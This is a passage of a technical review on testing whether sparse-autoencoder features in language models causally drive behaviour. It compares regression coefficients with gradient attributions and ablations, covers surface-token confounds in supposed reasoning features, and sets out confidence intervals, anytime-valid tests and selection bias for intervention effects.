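Guo and colleagues then compare the attribution with a prediction from regression. They regress the score on the activation's component along one latent's direction at the final token, and multiply the slope by the average edit. They prove that this prediction differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

$$\text{prediction} - \text{attribution} = \text{curvature} + \text{omitted variables} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}.$$

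Curvature, called the Stein residual, matters when the slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. Suppose $x$ is −1 or 1 equally often and the model computes $x^3$. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient, $3x^2$, is 3 at both. From either point, a small increase in $x$ raises the output about three times as much as the regression implies.

The omitted-variable term arises when the activations that vary with the latent across prompts differ from those the edit changes. Suppose two activations are always equal and the model uses only the second. A regression on the first has slope 1, but editing the first has no effect.

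The covariance term matters for ablation because the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity can vary together. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often, the model computes $x^2/4$, and ablation sets $x$ to 0. The average edit is −1 and the regression slope is 1/2, so the regression predicts an average change of −1/2. However, the edit is nonzero only when $x = 2$, where the gradient is 1, so the attribution is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1.

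In the last example, setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −1/2. The regression prediction is correct, but the attribution is twice the actual change because the gradient shrinks as $x$ approaches zero. Whether regression or attribution better predicts the effects of real edits is therefore an empirical question.

### Predictions against actual edits in four models

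Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE of between 16,384 and 131,072 latents at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming a capital city, giving an antonym and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to evaluate the predictions. They fitted each regression to prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a regression on a whole task mostly reflected differences between answers and lengths.

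They first steered along the directions with the largest coefficients, in steps of a quarter of a standard deviation. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 pairs of latent and task and was almost exactly the right size, while the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution's accuracy is unsurprising, because it is a derivative and the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

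Larger steps are a better test, and Guo and colleagues also used them on latents selected by FDFI. With steps as large as the latent's maximum activation, the attribution still had the right sign in about 95% to 98% of cases. With steps five times larger, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 65% to 74% of cases.

They also set FDFI-selected latents to zero one at a time. The table compares predictions from each prompt's own gradient with predictions from the regression. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

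| Model | Right sign: gradient | Right sign: regression | Average error: gradient | Average error: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The regression does worse than a coin flip because of how Guo and colleagues count its successes. It uses only the final token, so it predicts no change for the many latents that are never active there, and each of these predictions counts as a wrong sign. Their breakdown of 756 latent-task pairs allows a fairer comparison. The regression prediction and the attribution were both large enough to matter in 331 pairs, and they had the same sign in 217 of them (66%). So the regression contains some information about the direction of an effect, but it isn't reliable.

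Sampling noise in the coefficients accounts for some of the disagreement. In 141 of the FDFI-selected pairs, the coefficient and the steering attribution both differed significantly from zero, and in 27 of these (19%) they had opposite signs.

Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing latents. Each method selected up to ten latents per task, and they set all the selected latents to zero together on prompts not used for selection. The average effects below are calculated from the differences they reported, and the last column counts combinations of model and task.

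| Selection by | Average absolute effect | Attribution set had a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.07 | – |
| FDFI | 0.58 | 23 of 28 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.35 | 24 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Coefficient | 0.01 | 28 of 28 |

These results partly support using associations to choose what to test. FDFI uses only observed activations and outputs, yet its sets had more than half the effect of the attribution sets. When Guo and colleagues resampled tasks, the interval for the difference included zero. Coefficients were almost useless, but they were measured per unit of activation and so can be very large for a direction that hardly varies. The lasso on standardised features avoids that problem.

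The attribution is more practical than all these methods because it estimates the effect of the edit and needs only one backward pass per prompt. Regression is still useful when the score has no gradient, for example when the score records whether a sampled answer was true.

### What carries over to the adaptive lasso

Guo and colleagues fitted regressions on one latent at a time, not lassos or adaptive lassos, so figures such as 130 to 400 don't apply to those methods. The three causes of the gap do apply, but to different degrees.

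A regression on many features adjusts for the ones it includes, which should reduce the omitted-variable term, but features that the lasso drops can still contribute to that term. Curvature and the covariance between edit and gradient remain in any linear regression. Adaptive weights reduce shrinkage, which isn't one of the three terms, so they don't remove the gap.

All three terms are zero if the score is exactly linear in one layer's activations and the regression includes all of those activations. A valid interval for a full-model coefficient would then also be valid for the effect of an edit at that layer. These conditions are much stronger than sparsity or weak correlation among the features.

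The H-Neurons regression averages each neuron's score over the answer tokens, so it is less likely to miss a neuron that is inactive at the final token. When Guo and colleagues similarly averaged over the prompt's tokens, the share of latents for which the edit did not change the regression's output fell to 2% or less. But the regression's estimate still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, and it typically overstated the effect by a factor of 3 to 18.

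### Supposed reasoning features that follow surface tokens

A feature can also have a strong, reproducible association with a behaviour because it responds to words that often accompany that behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 SAE latents whose activations differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. In the main experiments, the average difference ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts from each source, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.05, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

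They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active by at least 0.2 standard deviations. This threshold is low, and using the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens made it easier to meet. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the share in the main experiments was still substantial, at between 23% and 66%.

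For latents that did not respond to inserted tokens, they asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what the latent detected and to write counterexamples, which were either texts without reasoning that activated the latent or paraphrases of reasoning that failed to activate it. None of the 248 latents they examined met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is very demanding, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and might find them for almost any latent. The result is good evidence that these latents aren't pure detectors of reasoning, but some could still respond partly to reasoning and partly to style.

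Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the latents while the model answered questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three latents. The first two drops are large, although Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract. A large change to a model's activations in almost any direction might damage its answers, so the drops are hard to interpret without a comparison with equally large changes in random directions.

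Fujisawa and Kondo used a control of this kind in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*. They trained crosscoders, a variant of the SAE, jointly on activations from a language model and a version of it fine-tuned on mathematics. Features specific to one of the two models reappeared across training seeds. But in 100 paired ablations, removing these features had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random control of the same magnitude. A sample of 100 could miss a small effect, but the result is a reason not to treat a feature's reproducibility as evidence that it drives the behaviour.

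### Whether separate effects add up

Suppose a model's score is the larger of two activations, both equal to 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Intervals for the separate effects would correctly contain zero but would not measure the joint effect.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how much such interactions matter. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents and recorded the output. They then fitted a formula that added up one effect per latent and tested it on new subsets. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised this to 0.996.

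These effects were therefore close to additive. However, the formula estimates each latent's average effect across many subsets, which can differ from the effect of removing that latent alone. In the example with two activations, the formula would give each an effect of 0.5, even though removing either one alone has no effect.

Additivity was also much weaker in a steering experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The correlation was 0.587 with separate effects and 0.779 with pairs. To get an interval for the effect of editing a group of features, a researcher should edit the whole group, because adding up the separate intervals can give the wrong answer.

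### Building an interval for an intervention effect

Once a researcher has chosen a feature or group of features using other data, an interval for its effect is much simpler than one for a coefficient:

1. State the population of prompts, the exact edit and the score.
2. Draw new prompts independently from that population.
3. Run the model on each prompt with and without the edit, and record the difference in the score.
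4. Report the average difference, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, 400 prompts give an interval of about ±0.05. The interval requires enough prompts for the average to be approximately normal, but not a linear formula or an assumption about how many features matter. Near-duplicate neurons don't widen it either, because the researcher edits one and leaves the other unchanged.

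Guo and colleagues use held-out prompts to compute similar intervals for attributions, averaging over many small groups of prompts. In simulations with sparse activations like those of an SAE, nominal 95% intervals for the attribution of an ablation contained the true value about 94% of the time. Intervals for the curvature term did so only 82% to 84% of the time, so the explanation of the gap is less certain than the attribution.

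### Sequential ablation tests

An ordinary confidence interval is valid when the number of prompts is fixed in advance. If a researcher keeps adding prompts and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, the interval will exclude zero too often. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses a test that remains valid whenever the researcher stops.

For each latent, the test compares runs with and without ablation and keeps a running total that works like a gambler's capital. It starts at 1, grows when the results suggest an effect, and shrinks when they don't. If the latent has no effect, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected capital never exceeds 1 and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the researcher continues testing.

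Khera tests many latents with e-BH, which controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the latents. With $K$ candidates and a target of 5%, it selects the $k$ latents with the most capital, where $k$ is the largest number for which each of them has at least $K/(0.05k)$. This threshold is higher than for a single test. With 89 candidates, selecting one latent requires capital of 1,780, and selecting six requires about 297 each.

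Khera tested 89 latents in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, and found six with effects. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. In simulations with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs and was more likely to find features with larger effects.

Knockoffs based on a normal distribution, which Enkhbayar used, found none of the latents in the same data. This doesn't show that knockoffs are less sensitive in general. With a 5% target, the exact knockoff procedure selects either at least 20 features or none, so it would be unlikely to find a group of only six.

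### Certified Interventional Fidelity

A test of whether an effect exists doesn't give its size. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals for the average of any score between 0 and 1, once the researcher has specified the prompts and the edits. The intervals, one for each sample size, form a *confidence sequence*, which means that with 95% probability they all contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check the results after each run and stop when the interval is narrow enough.

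The simplest version requires only that the score lie between 0 and 1. After 2,000 tests, its interval is the estimate ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 if the researcher had fixed the sample size in advance. A second version uses betting, much like Khera's test, and produces narrower intervals when the score varies little.

Asiaee tried both methods on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each test ran the model on a corrupted prompt but restored the activations of some attention heads, which move information between tokens, to their values on the original prompt. The score was the share of the model's original preference for the correct name that this recovered. The table shows how many tests each method needed to establish that the average score exceeded a given level.

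| Heads restored | Estimated average | Above 0.90: simple | Above 0.90: betting | Above 0.95: betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The betting intervals require little enough computation for routine use on a small model. They are less useful for weak effects, because Asiaee's score counts any recovery below zero as zero. A component that restores 20% of the preference on half the prompts and reduces it by 20% on the other half has a true average effect of zero, but its average score is 10%.

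The result also depends heavily on the edit. In a separate experiment with a small image classifier, Asiaee removed half of one layer's 512 units and checked how often the smaller network agreed with the original when both received the same internal edits. One version of the smaller network agreed 99% of the time when each edit replaced about 10% of the remaining activations with values from another image, but only 69% of the time when each edit replaced about half of them. An interval for the effect of "removing a neuron" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies whether the edit sets the neuron to zero, to its average or to a value from another prompt.

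### Why the prompts used for selection inflate the effect

Asiaee's guarantee applies to one target chosen in advance. If a researcher tests many components and reports the one with the largest effect, the uncorrected interval is too optimistic because of the same winner's curse that inflates selected coefficient estimates.

The same problem can occur when a regression selects the features and the researcher uses ablation only to check them. Suppose a latent is active on 20 of the selection prompts. In the wider population, it raises the score by 1 on half the prompts where it is active and lowers it by 1 on the other half, so its average effect is zero. By chance, it might raise the score on 15 of the 20 prompts and lower it on the other 5. The average score on these prompts is then 0.5 higher than it would be without the latent, so the regression may well select it. Ablating the latent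 on the same 20 prompts then lowers the average score by 0.5.

The ablation and the regression use the same unrepresentative prompts, so their agreement doesn't show that the effect holds more generally. On new prompts, the average effect would be close to zero. Repeating the ablation on the same prompts adds no evidence, because the model is deterministic and gives the same result. An imbalance of at least 15 to 5 in this direction has a probability of about 2%, so a search over 1,000 such latents would find about 21 with an imbalance that large.

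Testing the selected features on new prompts solves this problem, for the same reason that sample splitting works for coefficients. If new prompts aren't available, Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction for the number of components. With 348,160 neurons and the simple interval for a fixed sample size, this correction would require about 4.5 times as many prompts per neuron to keep the interval the same width. The researcher would also have to test every neuron in the search, including those the regression dropped.
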